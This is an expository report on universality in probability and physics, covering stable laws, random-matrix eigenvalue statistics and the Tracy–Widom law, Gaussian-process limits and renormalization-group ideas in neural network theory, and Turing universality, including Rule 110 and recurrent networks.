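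The Gaussian and Cauchy distributions belong to one family. For a symmetric random quantity X, let φ(t) be the average of cos(tX). When we add two independent symmetric quantities, their φ's multiply. Suppose φ(t) = e^(−|t|^α) for some 0 < α ≤ 2. The sum of two independent copies then has φ(t) = e^(−2|t|^α), and dividing the sum by 2^(1/α) restores the original function. Each α therefore gives a fixed point of adding two copies and rescaling, with its own rescaling factor. The factor is √2 for the Gaussian (α = 2) and 2 for the Cauchy (α = 1).

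Calvo, Cuchí and colleagues (2010), in *Generalized Central Limit Theorem and Renormalization Group*, obtained these distributions, the Lévy stable laws, by changing the rescaling factor in the coarse-graining step. They also studied which starting distributions flow to each law. Broadly, if the probability of a value larger than x falls off as x^(−α) with α below 2, sums flow to a stable law with that α. If it falls off faster than x^(−2), the variance is finite and sums flow to the Gaussian.

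Even the best-understood case of universality has classes, and a single number, the tail exponent α, separates them. The criterion is mathematically clear because it refers to the starting distribution, not the result. It is harder to use in practice because every finite dataset has a finite sample variance, and the rare large values that would reveal a heavy tail may not have occurred yet.

The theorem can also fail when the variables are dependent. In an interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast (*Transcript for Terence Tao*), Tao gives the example of mortgage defaults before the 2008 financial crisis. Suppose each of 100,000 borrowers has a 5 percent chance of defaulting. If the defaults are independent, the share of borrowers who default has a standard deviation of 0.07 percentage points. If every pair of defaults has a correlation of just 0.01, the standard deviation rises to 2.2 percentage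 points, about 32 times as much, and lending to more people barely reduces it.

At a critical point, correlations extend over the whole system. A square block of the two-dimensional Ising model with L spins on each side contains L² spins. Their total would typically be about L if they were independent, but at the critical temperature it is proportional to L^(15/8), where 15/8 is the growth exponent x of the magnetic field. *Law without law or "just" limit theorems?* (2018) explains that such a system needs a different way of grouping the variables and a different limit theorem, whose limit can be non-Gaussian. In this sense, critical phenomena are a branch of the theory of limit theorems, for strongly dependent variables.

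### Wigner's nuclei

The eigenvalues of a large random matrix are also strongly dependent, but here mathematicians can often calculate the limits exactly. A matrix is a square grid of numbers that turns one list of numbers into another. For some nonzero lists, the matrix simply multiplies every entry by the same number, which is called an eigenvalue.

In quantum mechanics, the possible energies of a system are the eigenvalues of a matrix called its Hamiltonian. Nobody could write down an accurate Hamiltonian for a uranium nucleus, which has more than 200 interacting particles. According to the Institute for Advanced Study's *From Prime Numbers to Nuclear Physics and Beyond*, the physicist Eugene Wigner proposed using random matrices instead in 1951. His method was to fill a large matrix with random numbers, constrained only by the symmetries of the nucleus, and use the statistics of its eigenvalues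 to predict the statistics of the energy levels.

Wigner could not hope to predict individual energy levels in this way, or even how many there are per unit of energy. The prediction is about the pattern of gaps between levels, measured in units of the average gap. Deift compares the procedure to looking at a slide through a microscope. The scientist may centre the slide and adjust the focus until there is on average one data point per unit of length, but may change nothing else before comparing the pattern with that of random matrices. Centring and scaling play the same role here as subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation in the central limit theorem.

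There are three main symmetry classes, which researchers label β = 1, 2 and 4. This β counts the real numbers in each off-diagonal entry and has no connection with the critical exponent β. A matrix of size two shows how it affects the gaps. If the diagonal entries are a and c and the off-diagonal entry is b, the gap between the two eigenvalues is

√((a − c)² + 4|b|²).

The gap vanishes only if a equals c and all β parts of b are zero, which makes β + 1 conditions. The chance that all of them hold to within a small distance s is proportional to s^(β+1), so the probability density of a gap of size s is proportional to s^β. Small gaps are therefore rare, which physicists call level repulsion.

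For β = 1, Wigner guessed that the formula for a matrix of size two would also be a good approximation for large ones. This is Wigner's surmise:

p(s) = (π/2) s e^(−πs²/4),

where s is the gap divided by the average gap. The chance of a gap below 0.1 is then 1 − e^(−0.00785), or about 0.8 percent. Independent points scattered along a line, which follow what probabilists call Poisson statistics, have a 9.5 percent chance. Among 1,000 gaps, a physicist would expect about 8 that small in the first case and 95 in the second.

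| Case | Entries | Typical system | Chance of a gap below 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent points | none | unrelated events | 9.5% |
| β = 1 (orthogonal) | real numbers | heavy nuclei | 0.8% |
| β = 2 (unitary) | complex numbers | systems in a magnetic field | 0.1% |
| β = 4 (symplectic) | quaternions (four real numbers) | some systems with half-integer spin | 0.002% |

Wigner's surmise is not exact for large matrices. For β = 1, the true density starts out as π²s/6 instead of πs/2, which is about 5 percent steeper and raises the chance of a spacing below a tenth of the mean from 0.78 to 0.82 percent. For β = 2, Deift gives the exact spacing law as the second derivative of a determinant built from the sine kernel, sin(πu)/(πu).

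The **sine kernel** also gives a simpler formula. For β = 2, the density of eigenvalues at distance r from a given one, compared with the average density, is

1 − (sin πr / πr)².

This ratio is 0.03 at r = 0.1, 0.59 at r = 0.5 and exactly 1 at r = 1. The eigenvalues are also far more evenly spread than independent points. In a stretch where we expect 100 eigenvalues, Deift's formula for the variance gives a standard deviation of 0.9 in their number, compared with 10 for independent points.

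The same formula appears in number theory. Hayes (2003) recounts a conversation over tea in 1972, when the number theorist Hugh Montgomery described a result about the zeros of the Riemann zeta function, which governs the distribution of prime numbers. The physicist Freeman Dyson recognised the formula as the one for random Hermitian matrices (the β = 2 class), and so as a model for the energy levels of a heavy nucleus. According to the Riemann hypothesis, the nontrivial zeros all lie on a single line. The claim that the gaps between them match those between eigenvalues of random matrices is separate and more detailed.

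### The largest eigenvalue

At the ends of the spectrum the eigenvalues thin out, and a different law takes over. Consider an N × N matrix with complex entries of variance 1. Its eigenvalues lie mostly between −2√N and 2√N, with a density in the shape of a semicircle. In 1994 Craig Tracy and Harold Widom found the limiting distribution of

N^(1/6) (λ_max − 2√N)

for Gaussian matrices, where λ_max is the largest eigenvalue. For N = 1,000, the formula puts the largest eigenvalue at about 62.7 on average, just inside the edge at 63.2, with a standard deviation of 0.3.

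The Tracy–Widom distribution is lopsided, falling off faster on the left. Quanta Magazine's *At the Far Ends of a New Universal Law* reports that the physicist Satya Majumdar and his collaborators calculated how rare large departures are. The rate depends on N on the right and on N² on the left, because one eigenvalue can move to the right alone, but the largest can be far to the left only if all N eigenvalues crowd together despite repelling one another.

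This distribution also describes systems that contain no matrix. One example is the longest sequence that increases from left to right in a random ordering of the numbers from 1 to N, where the sequence may skip numbers. In 1999 Jinho Baik, Deift and Kurt Johansson proved that the fluctuations in its length follow the Tracy–Widom law for β = 2. For N = 10,000 the length is typically about 192, give or take 4. For any ordering, the length equals the number of piles at the end of patience sorting, a form of solitaire. The player deals the shuffled cards one by one, placing each on the leftmost pile whose top card is higher, or on a new pile if there is none.

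The Tracy-Widom law also appears in experiments. In 2010 Kazumasa Takeuchi reported that the boundary between two phases of a liquid crystal fluctuates according to it. *Beyond the Gaussian Universality Class* (Corwin, 2012) placed random growth, polymers, particle systems and matrices in a single new universality class. It is less clear which systems belong to this class than which belong to the Gaussian one. The mathematical physicist Herbert Spohn told Quanta Magazine, "No one really knows what you need in order to get Tracy-Widom."

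### The Wigner–Dyson–Mehta conjecture

The exact formulas above come from special matrices, mainly Gaussian ones. Wigner, Dyson and Madan Lal Mehta conjectured that the gaps between eigenvalues depend only on β for any large **Wigner matrix**, meaning one whose entries are independent apart from the symmetry, with mean zero and equal variance. The entries could be Gaussian, or each could be +1 or −1 with equal probability.

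The conjecture stood for decades because the exact methods require the probability of a matrix to stay the same under a change of coordinates, which is not true of most Wigner matrices. The special ensembles have this property, so one can write down a formula for their eigenvalues directly. By 2005, mathematicians had proved universality for broad families of matrices with this property, as Deift's survey recounts. For general Wigner matrices, Alexander Soshnikov proved universality at the edge in 1999. He showed that the limit depends only on the mean and variance of the entries, so the limit Tracy and Widom had already calculated for Gaussian matrices had to hold for the others too.

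Two groups announced proofs for the interior of the spectrum almost simultaneously in 2009. László Erdős, Sandrine Péché, José Ramírez, Benjamin Schlein and Horng-Tzer Yau used Dyson's idea of letting every entry of the matrix drift at random, so that the matrix gradually becomes Gaussian. In suitable units, the eigenvalues as a whole need a time of about 1 to reach their Gaussian arrangement, but the gaps between neighbouring eigenvalues settle into the Gaussian pattern after a time of only about 1/N. At some times, the drift has lasted long enough for the gaps to settle but has hardly changed them, so their pattern must have been nearly Gaussian at the start.

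Terence Tao and Van Vu instead adapted Lindeberg's swapping method, replacing the matrix entries one at a time. There are about N² entries, each of size about 1/√N after scaling. If only the first three moments (the averages of the first three powers) of the old and new entries match, each swap can leave an error of about N^(−2), so the total over N² swaps may not vanish. If the fourth moments also match, the error per swap drops to about N^(−5/2) and the total goes to zero.

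Members of the two groups then combined their methods and proved the conjecture for all Hermitian Wigner matrices whose entries have exponentially decaying tails. Later work weakened the tail condition, requiring only that a high enough moment of the entries be finite. Researchers also extended the theorems to real matrices and certain random graphs.

### Matrices that behave differently

Finite variance is enough for the central limit theorem but not for the Tracy–Widom law. Suppose the chance of an entry larger than x falls off as x^(−α). The largest of roughly N² entries will be about N^(2/α), whereas the semicircle ends at 2√N. If α is less than 4, the largest entry eventually exceeds this edge as N grows and produces an eigenvalue of about its own size outside the semicircle. For α = 3 and N equal to a million, the largest entry is on the order of 10,000, while the edge is at 2,000.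 The largest eigenvalue then has the same statistics as the largest entry. The gaps between eigenvalues in the interior are less sensitive, since a few huge entries disturb only a few eigenvalues. When α falls below 2, the variance is infinite and the semicircle law fails as well.

Setting most of the entries to zero can also change the result. In an N × N band matrix, the entry in row i and column j is zero unless i and j differ by less than a width w. Yan Fyodorov and Alexander Mirlin conjectured in 1991 that the gaps between eigenvalues follow random-matrix statistics if w is much larger than √N and are like those of independent points if w is much smaller. For N = 10,000, the threshold is a width of about 100. As of Deift's 2016 review, the proofs had not reached the threshold from either side, and the methods that had settled the Wigner case did not carry over directly.

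Band matrices of any width can belong to the same symmetry class, so β alone doesn't determine the eigenvalue statistics. They also depend on whether the eigenvectors spread over all the coordinates or concentrate on a few. If two eigenvectors occupy separate sets of coordinates, their eigenvalues hardly affect each other and can lie close together. Dimension plays a comparable role in the physics of critical points, since it determines how many neighbours a spin can influence.

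### Universality without a phase transition

Deift uses "universality" for any case in which the same large-scale behaviour emerges from different small-scale details, though he notes in a footnote that physicists usually reserve the word for the scaling laws of critical phenomena. His first example is the second law of thermodynamics, which sets the same maximum efficiency for every heat engine working between two given temperatures. He contrasts this way of thinking with mathematicians' tendency to regard two problems as the same only if they can construct an exact correspondence between them. He thinks the newer results suggest a "macroscopic mathematics".

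Universality is a claim about convergence in both physics and probability, but different things converge. Magnets in the same universality class share a set of exponents and certain ratios and curves, while the central limit theorem and the sine kernel give complete probability distributions. The probability results also usually have no critical temperature to find. The eigenvalue gaps of a Wigner matrix match the limit after only a shift and a change of scale, and there is no point at which they suddenly start to match.

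The Tracy–Widom law may be linked to phase transitions. Majumdar, Grégory Schehr and Peter Forrester noticed in 2011 that its two tails look like the two sides of one. In the left tail, all N eigenvalues act together and the energy grows as N², while in the right tail they act separately and the energy grows as N. The transition is third-order, meaning that the first discontinuity appears in the third derivative of the energy. Majumdar and Schehr think this explains why the law is so widespread. Kadanoff told Quanta Magazine that he had long expected such a link, but that mathematicians would want a proof that a universality class of third-order transitions exists.

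Tao (2012), in *E pluribus unum*, brings many of these cases together for a general audience and warns that the rigorous foundation of universality is "not yet satisfactory in all cases". The blog post *universality in mathematics* (2016) lists the law of large numbers, the central limit theorem and Benford's law among his examples. Under Benford's law, which describes many sets of data, such as company accounts, the first digit of a number is 1 about 30 percent of the time and 9 less than 5 percent of the time. The law can arise when each number is the product of many random factors. The number's logarithm is then a sum of many random terms, and the fractional part of that sum, which determines the first digit, spreads out evenly. This limit doesn't depend even on the mean and variance of the terms.

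Universality can be proved for a mathematical object with a specified kind of randomness, but the Hamiltonian of a real nucleus is fixed by nature, not drawn at random. The theorems of Erdős, Yau, Tao, Vu and their co-authors show that a wide class of random matrices have the same gap statistics, which makes Wigner's model much less arbitrary. The evidence that a uranium nucleus behaves like a typical member of the ensemble comes from measuring its energy levels, not from these theorems.

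## Universality classes in the theory of neural networks

A neural network's initial weights are random, so the limit theorems of the previous section apply directly to an untrained network. With the uranium nucleus, by contrast, physicists had to argue that a fixed system resembles a random one. Researchers have used the randomness of the initial weights to prove convergence results about neural networks, and in some of these results "universality" means exactly what it means to physicists and probabilists.

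### Wide networks before training

Take a network with one hidden layer of n units. Unit j computes a weighted total hⱼ(x) of the input x and puts out σ(hⱼ(x)), where σ is the activation function. One common choice is ReLU, which replaces negative totals with zero, and another is tanh, an S-shaped curve that levels off at −1 and 1. The output of the network is

z(x) = √(C/n) · (v₁σ(h₁(x)) + … + vₙσ(hₙ(x))),

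where C is a constant and the output weights v are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1. This is a sum of n random terms divided by √n, so by the central limit theorem z(x) is nearly Gaussian when n is large, whatever the distribution of the v's.

The same holds jointly for the outputs at several inputs. The network is therefore close to a **Gaussian process**, a random function whose values at any finite list of inputs follow a joint Gaussian distribution. Its mean is zero, so its **kernel** determines it completely. The kernel K(x, y) is the average of z(x)z(y) over the random weights, and it measures how strongly the outputs at x and y vary together. *Gaussian Process Behaviour in Wide Deep Neural Networks* (2018) credits the one-hidden-layer result to Radford Neal, who published it in 1996.

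Deeper networks need a further argument, because all the units in one layer receive the same signals from the layer before and so are not independent. Hanin (2021), in *Random Neural Networks in the Infinite Width Limit as Gaussian Processes*, dealt with this by holding the earlier layer fixed. The units in the next layer are then independent and nearly Gaussian, and they share a variance that is itself an average over the many units of the earlier layer. As the width grows, the law of large numbers makes this average settle on a constant, and the dependence disappears. The kernel of each layer then follows from the one before:

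K′(x, y) = C_b + C_W · E[σ(z₁)σ(z₂)].

Here z₁ and z₂ are Gaussian variables whose variances and covariance come from the previous layer's kernel. C_W sets the variance of the weights, and C_b is the variance of the biases, the constants that each unit adds to its total.

This formula depends on the weight distribution only through its variance, so Gaussian weights and weights that are +1 or −1 with equal probability, scaled in the same way, give the same limit. *Beyond IID weights* (2023) extends the result to some sparse and low-rank weight matrices, whose entries are not independent. The limit still depends on the activation function, which appears inside the average, on the depth, which is the number of times the formula applies, and on the geometry of the data, because the recursion starts from the inner products between inputs.

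Hanin also identifies two places where universality fails. Each first-layer neuron sums one term per input entry, and the number of entries stays fixed, so the distribution of the first-layer weights affects the limit. Biases don't shrink as the width grows, so non-Gaussian biases leave the output non-Gaussian at any width.

### How fast the limit arrives

We can calculate the size of the corrections for one hidden layer of ReLU units with Gaussian first-layer weights and no biases, scaled so that the output has variance 1. Three choices of output weights have the same limit but approach it differently:

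| Output weights | Skewness of the output | Excess kurtosis of the output |
|---|---|---|
| +1 or −1 | 0 | 3/n |
| Gaussian | 0 | 15/n |
| Exponential, shifted to mean zero | 4.5/√n | 51/n |

At a width of 1,000, the excess kurtosis is 0.003 for the first network and 0.015 for the second. The 1/width rate that theorists often give for the corrections is right for weights that are symmetric about zero. Lopsided weights can leave a skewness that shrinks only like 1/√width, and at the same width the third network's skewness is 0.14.

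The best general guarantees have this slower rate. In *Universality in Deep Neural Networks*, Giovagnini, Kotitsas and Romito (2026) studied networks with Gaussian biases and a smooth, bounded activation function such as tanh. They proved that the distance between the output's distribution and its Gaussian limit is at most a constant times the sum of 1/√width over the hidden layers. Their proof applies Lindeberg's swapping method one layer at a time. Applied directly, the method works only if each layer is far wider than the sixth power of the next layer's width, so a layer of ten units would need more than a million units in the layer before it. Giovagnini and colleagues avoid this requirement by using the later layers, which already have Gaussian weights, to smooth out the effect of each swap.

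All these results apply when the number of training examples stays fixed while the width grows. Ariosto (2024), in *Statistical Physics of Deep Neural Networks*, studied trained networks whose width and number of examples grow in proportion, and found a link to a different limit, the Student's t-process, which has heavier tails than a Gaussian process.

### The same kernel from different units

Take two networks with 10,000 ReLU units each in a single hidden layer, give their first layers independent Gaussian weights, and feed both the same inputs, each a list of 100 numbers with length 1. The similarity between inputs x and y inside one network is

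(2/n) · (σ(h₁(x))σ(h₁(y)) + … + σ(hₙ(x))σ(hₙ(y))).

This is an average of n independent terms, so by the law of large numbers it approaches a fixed value as n grows. For inputs separated by an angle θ, that value is (sin θ + (π − θ) cos θ)/π, which is 1 for identical inputs, 0.609 at 60 degrees and 0.318 at 90 degrees. With 10,000 units, each network's average at 90 degrees has a standard deviation of about 0.0095, and the two networks typically differ by about 0.013.

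The individual units don't match. The weights of a typical unit in the first network point about 68 degrees away from those of the unit closest in direction among the second network's 10,000.

Suppose we now train only the output weights of each network, using squared error and a penalty on large weights. Each network's predictions then depend on its hidden units only through the kernel, so the two networks learn nearly the same function from the same data.

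The agreement can persist when all the layers are trained. Zavatone-Veth, Bordelon and Pehlevan (2025), in *Summary statistics of learning link changing neural representations to behavior*, trained networks with three hidden layers of 2,000 tanh units on a small classification task with ten examples. Some networks started from Gaussian weights and others from weights of +1 or −1. After training, the weights of the two groups had different distributions, but there was no substantial difference in the layers' kernels or in the matching tables that compare gradients. In the limit of large width, the two kinds of table are enough to predict a network's performance throughout training.

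### When the data can be treated as Gaussian

Another universality claim concerns the data. Suppose a linear model has p features and n training examples, both large and of similar size. **Gaussian universality** holds if replacing each example's features with Gaussian ones that have the same means and covariances leaves the trained model's test error unchanged in the limit.

This would be useful if it held generally, since exact formulas for the test error are available when the features are Gaussian. *Characterization of Gaussian Universality Breakdown in High-Dimensional Empirical Risk Minimization* (Yaakoubi, Louart and colleagues, 2026) notes that the literature uses "universality" in "several inequivalent ways", and separates three claims. Performance universality is the claim above about test error. Score universality is the claim that the model's raw prediction on a new example follows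 a Gaussian distribution, and minimizer universality is the claim that the learned weights do. Researchers have established performance universality in many settings with squared-error loss, and in settings where the scores become Gaussian.

The Gaussian substitute can predict the test error correctly even when the scores are not Gaussian. Yaakoubi and colleagues trained a regression model on 50 examples with 30 two-peaked features, and varied the loss from squared error towards absolute error. With pure squared error, the prediction was correct although the scores were visibly non-Gaussian. It failed once they mixed in some absolute error.

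Wen, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *When does Gaussian equivalence fail and how to fix it*, show why the loss matters. Their model uses random features like those in the two networks above. Mathematicians have proved Gaussian universality for such models when the number of examples, the number of features and the length d of the input all grow in proportion. Wen and colleagues instead let the numbers of examples and features grow as d². They compared a random polynomial target that depends a little on every direction in the input space with a target that depends on a single direction u, through a term such as (G² − 1)/√2, where G = u·x is Gaussian.

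That term has mean 0 and variance 1, like a standard Gaussian, but it is never below −0.71, while a Gaussian is 24 percent of the time. It is positive 32 percent of the time, against 50 percent for the Gaussian. A model that learns the target also picks up this skew. Squared loss depends only on means and covariances, so it is the same for the model and its Gaussian substitute. A classifier's error rate depends on how often predictions fall on the wrong side of a threshold, so the substitute gives the wrong rate. In simulations with d = 50, the substitute's predictions were right for the random polynomial under every loss, but wrong for the single-direction target whenever the training loss or the test loss was not quadratic.

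The central limit theorem fails here because one term stays large no matter how many others there are. Wen and colleagues fix this by keeping that component unchanged and replacing only the rest with Gaussian features. They prove that the resulting model gives the correct training and test errors for a large class of targets. Their criterion meets the requirement stated at the start of this report because it refers to the target and the loss, which a researcher can specify before measuring any error.

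### Classes of activation functions

The physicists Daniel Roberts and Sho Yaida, working with Hanin, sort activation functions into universality classes in *The Principles of Deep Learning Theory* (2021). In their version of the renormalization group, each layer is a coarse-graining step, and the depth of the network takes the place of length scale. To describe a network's output, they average over the signals one layer at a time, starting with the first, and follow how the distribution of the signals changes.

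For one input, the kernel recursion reduces to a rule for a single number K, the average squared signal in a layer:

K′ = C_b + C_W · E[σ(z)²],

where z is Gaussian with variance K. For most choices of C_b and C_W, K either grows exponentially with depth or converges exponentially on a fixed value, and the difference between two inputs can also grow or shrink exponentially. A very deep network then loses track of its input. Tuning the two constants can prevent this, just as an experimenter tunes temperature and pressure to reach a fluid's critical point.

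Roberts, Yaida and Hanin find three ways in which this tuning can work, depending on the activation function:

- For ReLU and other functions that scale in proportion to their input on each side of zero, K keeps whatever value it starts with. ReLU needs C_b = 0 and C_W = 2.
- For tanh and sine, K shrinks towards zero as a power of the depth.
- For two smooth relatives of ReLU, called SWISH and GELU, K approaches a nonzero value, also as a power law.

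Tanh and sine both belong to the second class. With C_b = 0 and C_W = 1, the rule for small K is approximately K′ = K − 2K² for tanh and K′ = K − K² for sine. After ℓ layers, K is therefore about 1/(2ℓ) for tanh and 1/ℓ for sine, or 0.005 and 0.01 after 100 layers. The exponent is the same but the amplitude differs, as with the density gap in two fluids of the same class.

Some differences grow with depth, however. In a ReLU network of width n with Gaussian weights, each layer multiplies the ratio of the average of K² to the square of the average of K by 1 + 5/n. At a width of 1,000, the relative variance of K is about 0.05 after 10 layers and 0.65 after 100. In the language of the renormalization group, the finite-width correction is relevant. Its strength depends on the ratio of depth to width, so a network of fixed width moves away from the Gaussian limit as it gets deeper.

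Tamai, Okubo and colleagues (2023), in *Universal Scaling Laws of Absorbing Phase Transitions in Artificial Deep Neural Networks*, go further and measure critical exponents. They follow two inputs through an untrained network. The two signals become identical with depth in the ordered phase and stay different in the chaotic phase. Once the signals coincide they can't separate, so the transition resembles one in which a population can die out but can't come back.

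The order parameter is 1 minus the correlation between the two signals. In infinitely wide, fully connected networks with activation functions such as tanh, it grows in proportion to the distance from the critical point, so its exponent β is 1. The depth over which signals settle also diverges with exponent 1. Both exponents match the mean-field class of such transitions. After rescaling, the curves for different activation functions coincide, like the coexistence curves of the eight fluids in Guggenheim's plot. For convolutional networks, which apply the same small filter at every position in an image, simulations suggest a different class, directed percolation, which also describes a fluid seeping in one direction through a porous material. Tamai and colleagues found that tuning a deep network to the transition is necessary but not sufficient for the best performance after training.

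### Renormalizing what a network learns

The activation-function classes describe networks before training. In *Renormalization group for deep neural networks*, Peraza Coppola, Helias and Ringel (2025) apply the renormalization group to trained networks, aiming to explain **learning curves**, which show how a network's error falls as the number of training examples P rises. These curves often follow power laws whose form varies little across network designs.

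They start with a very wide network and train it by gradient descent with added noise and a penalty on large weights. Its output is then a Gaussian process, which they split into modes. A mode is a pattern over the possible inputs, and the kernel gives each mode k an eigenvalue λₖ, which measures how readily the network produces that pattern. For many real datasets the eigenvalues follow a power law, λₖ ∝ k^−(1+α). On average, the trained network reproduces a fraction

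λₖ / (λₖ + κ/P)

of the target's component in mode k, where κ is the strength of the noise. The network therefore learns modes with λₖ well above κ/P and hardly learns those well below it. The boundary lies at k_P = (P/κ)^(1/(1+α)). For α = 0.2, ten times as much data moves the boundary up by a factor of 6.8.

The coarse-graining step removes the modes with the smallest eigenvalues, from k = Λ/ℓ up to the highest mode Λ. The rescaling step multiplies every remaining k by ℓ, so the highest mode is again Λ, and adjusts the size of the outputs to match. Peraza Coppola and colleagues add a perturbation of strength U, proportional to the square of the total squared error over all modes. This perturbation can represent the effect of finite width or a change in the loss function.

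In a magnet, each perturbation near a fixed point grows or shrinks with a single exponent y. Here the calculation doesn't produce a single exponent, because the modes are labeled by whole numbers and the perturbation links every mode to every other, whereas the interactions in a magnet link only nearby spins. When we expand the effect of U in powers of U, stretching k usually turns each sum over modes into a factor of ℓ. In some terms, though, a mode's fluctuation pairs with itself, which removes one sum and its factor of ℓ. At most one factor is lost for each power of U, so the effective exponent can lie anywhere between γ − 1 and γ, where γ is the value expected from rescaling alone.

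Peraza Coppola and colleagues call this range a **scaling interval**. The perturbation is irrelevant if γ is below 0 and relevant if γ is above 1. If γ is between 0 and 1, the interval alone doesn't determine whether the perturbation is relevant. In their simplest case, γ = 2(1 + α), so for α = 0.2 the interval runs from 1.4 to 2.4 and the perturbation is relevant.

Although coarse-graining increases differences in U, networks that differ at small P become more alike as P increases, and all approach the Gaussian process, which is the fixed point of the flow. Coarse-graining stops at the boundary k_P because the data already fix the modes below it. More data raise the boundary, so fewer modes are removed and U grows less. In magnets of the same universality class, by contrast, differences fade under coarse-graining.

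The approach can be very slow. In the simulations, with α = 0.2, the slowest-falling part of the error shrinks as P^(−1/6), and the slowest correction to it shrinks as P^(−1/3). The ratio of the correction to the error therefore shrinks only as P^(−1/6), so reducing it tenfold takes a million times as much data. Peraza Coppola and colleagues say that such corrections may be significant at any realistic amount of data.

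They also tested whether the flow can relate two networks of different sizes. They trained one system on 1,000 examples and another on 500, and used the flow equations to choose the smaller system's noise strength and U. With these settings, the two systems' errors, suitably scaled, matched on the modes they shared. With the original settings, the smaller system did worse.

The theory depends on strong regularization (large κ). In this approximation, it predicts the same error on training and test data, so it can't describe overfitting. The flow equations also depend explicitly on the scale, so they have no fixed point like the one that governs the three-dimensional Ising model. The theory has not yet been compared quantitatively with the learning curves of real-world networks.

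A more basic difficulty is defining "scale". In a fluid, scale is a measurable distance. Peraza Coppola and colleagues write that deep learning lacks "a precise, let alone a canonical, notion" of scale in data or models, or of how to coarse-grain them. They order modes by kernel eigenvalue, while Roberts, Yaida and Hanin use depth. The two choices give different flows, fixed points and lists of relevant perturbations, so calling a detail of a network "irrelevant" is meaningful only if we specify the coarse-graining.

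### Kernels and features

In these results, networks agree in their kernels, exponents, learning curves and distributions of outputs. Most of the infinite-width theory describes a population of networks. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) points out that this literature almost always studies how the output for a fixed input varies over random weights. Understanding one particular network requires fixing the weights and studying how the output varies over inputs.

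Kernels describe individual networks, but they leave out what each unit does. Zavatone-Veth and colleagues note that a kernel stays the same if we rotate a layer's activations, replacing each unit's activation with a suitable weighted sum of all of them. A unit that responded to one thing may then respond weakly to many. The network's output also stays the same if we rotate the next layer's weights to compensate.

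If two layers of equal width have exactly the same kernel, a rotation turns one into the other, so every direction in the first layer has a counterpart in the second that responds identically to every input. If a direction in the first layer detects curves, its counterpart does too, but the same holds for directions that match no concept a person could name. The kernel doesn't distinguish a curve detector from an arbitrary mixture of units, so theorems about kernels can't show that different networks single out the same features.

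## Turing universality

The last three sections dealt with convergence claims. Turing universality is a capacity claim, and the theory of computation gives it an exact definition.

A Turing machine's table of rules refers to a finite set of states and to a head that sits on one cell of the tape. For the current state and the symbol under the head, the table gives the symbol to write, the direction to move and the next state. For example, a machine that swaps 0s and 1s needs one working state, A, and three rules:

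| State | Reads | Writes | Moves | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | right | A |
| A | 1 | 0 | right | A |
| A | blank | blank | right | halt |

A machine U is **universal** if every Turing machine M has a program p for which U(p, x) = M(x) on every input x. If M runs forever on x, U must also run forever on (p, x). The program may depend on M but not on x. Otherwise p could contain the answer, and a machine that copies its program to the output would count as universal.

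The universal machine U works by table lookup. The program p encodes M's table, so the first rule above might become A01RA. U's tape holds p, followed by M's current state and a copy of M's tape, with a mark at M's head position. To simulate one step, U finds the marked symbol, searches p for the matching rule, overwrites the symbol, shifts the mark and updates M's state. M can have far more states than U, because a larger M only makes p longer.

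### Simulation by encoding

Many universal systems look nothing like a Turing machine. To prove that a system H is universal, we show that it can simulate any Turing machine M. This requires an encoding E that translates each configuration of M (its state, tape and head position) into a configuration of H. Whenever M goes from c to c′ in one step, H must go from E(c) to E(c′) in some number of steps. Translating back at the end gives M's output. The encoding has to be simple, because a complicated one could do the computation itself.

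Rule 110 is a famous example. It acts on an endless row of cells that each hold 0 or 1. All the cells update at once, and each new value depends on the cell and its two neighbours:

| Left neighbour, cell, right neighbour | 111 | 110 | 101 | 100 | 011 | 010 | 001 | 000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New value of the cell | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The bottom row, read as a binary number, is 110. A single 1 among 0s grows into 11, then 111, 1101, 11111 and 110001.

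In 2004 Matthew Cook published a proof that Rule 110 is universal. On a suitable repeating background, certain patterns drift along the row and can change when they collide. Cook arranged streams of these patterns so that their collisions carry out the steps of a cyclic tag system, which repeatedly deletes the first symbol of a string and sometimes adds symbols at the end. Cyclic tag systems can simulate any Turing machine.

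A laptop with unlimited memory can compute exactly the same functions as Rule 110. The laptop's processor fetches instructions from memory and executes them, while Rule 110 has only a row of cells that all follow the same rule. We could know every circuit in the laptop without knowing which patterns drift along the row or what happens when they collide.

### What follows from universality

No Turing machine can decide, for every program p and input x, whether a universal machine U halts when it runs p on x, written U(p, x). Suppose a Turing machine H could. Then H could be used to build a Turing machine D that takes a program p, runs forever if U(p, p) halts, and halts if U(p, p) runs forever. Since D is a Turing machine, it has a program d for U, so U(d, d) halts exactly when D halts on d. But D halts on d exactly when U(d, d) runs forever. This is a contradiction, so H can't exist.

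This limit applies to every universal system. For example, no general procedure can determine whether a given starting row of Rule 110 will ever produce a given pattern.

Rice's theorem extends the result to program behaviour. If some programs compute a function with a given property, such as outputting 0 for some input, and others don't, no general procedure can decide which do. The theorem doesn't cover properties of a program's text, such as its length, or whether a program halts within 1,000 steps, which we can check by running it. It also doesn't rule out proving that a particular program has the property.

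A universal system can be slow. Cook's original construction could take exponentially longer than the Turing machine it simulated, though Turlough Neary and Damien Woods later found a version with only polynomial slowdown. Two universal systems can also work differently inside, as Rule 110 and the laptop do. Finally, universality guarantees that a suitable program exists, but not that a learning process will find it. This last limit matters most for neural networks.

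### Recurrent networks

A recurrent network feeds its units' activations back into the network, so each state depends on the previous one. Siegelmann and Sontag (1992) proved in *On The Computational Power Of Neural Nets* that such networks can simulate any Turing machine. The units in their networks output σ(z), which is 0 for z below 0, z for z between 0 and 1, and 1 for z above 1.

They treated the tape as two stacks, one for each side of the head, and stored each stack in a single activation q. A 0 in the stack becomes the digit 1 in base 4, and a 1 becomes the digit 3. The stack 1, 0, 1, read from the top, is therefore

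q = 3/4 + 1/16 + 3/64 = 0.859375.

The network reads the top symbol by computing σ(4q − 2), which here is σ(1.4375) = 1. It removes that 1 by computing 4q − 3 = 0.4375, which is 1/4 + 3/16, the code for the stack 0, 1. It adds a 1 to the top by computing q/4 + 3/4. Each operation is a weighted sum followed by σ, which is all that the units can compute.

Siegelmann and Sontag calculated that 1,058 units are enough for a universal network, and that it simulates each step of a Turing machine in about four steps of its own. No general procedure can therefore decide whether a given unit in such a network will ever have the value 0.

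The universality result assumes that activations have unlimited precision. Each stored symbol takes two binary digits, so a standard 64-bit number, which keeps 53 significant binary digits, can hold only about 26 symbols. If units can output only 0 or 1, the network has finitely many states and is no longer universal. If the weights can be arbitrary real numbers, a network can compute functions that no Turing machine can.

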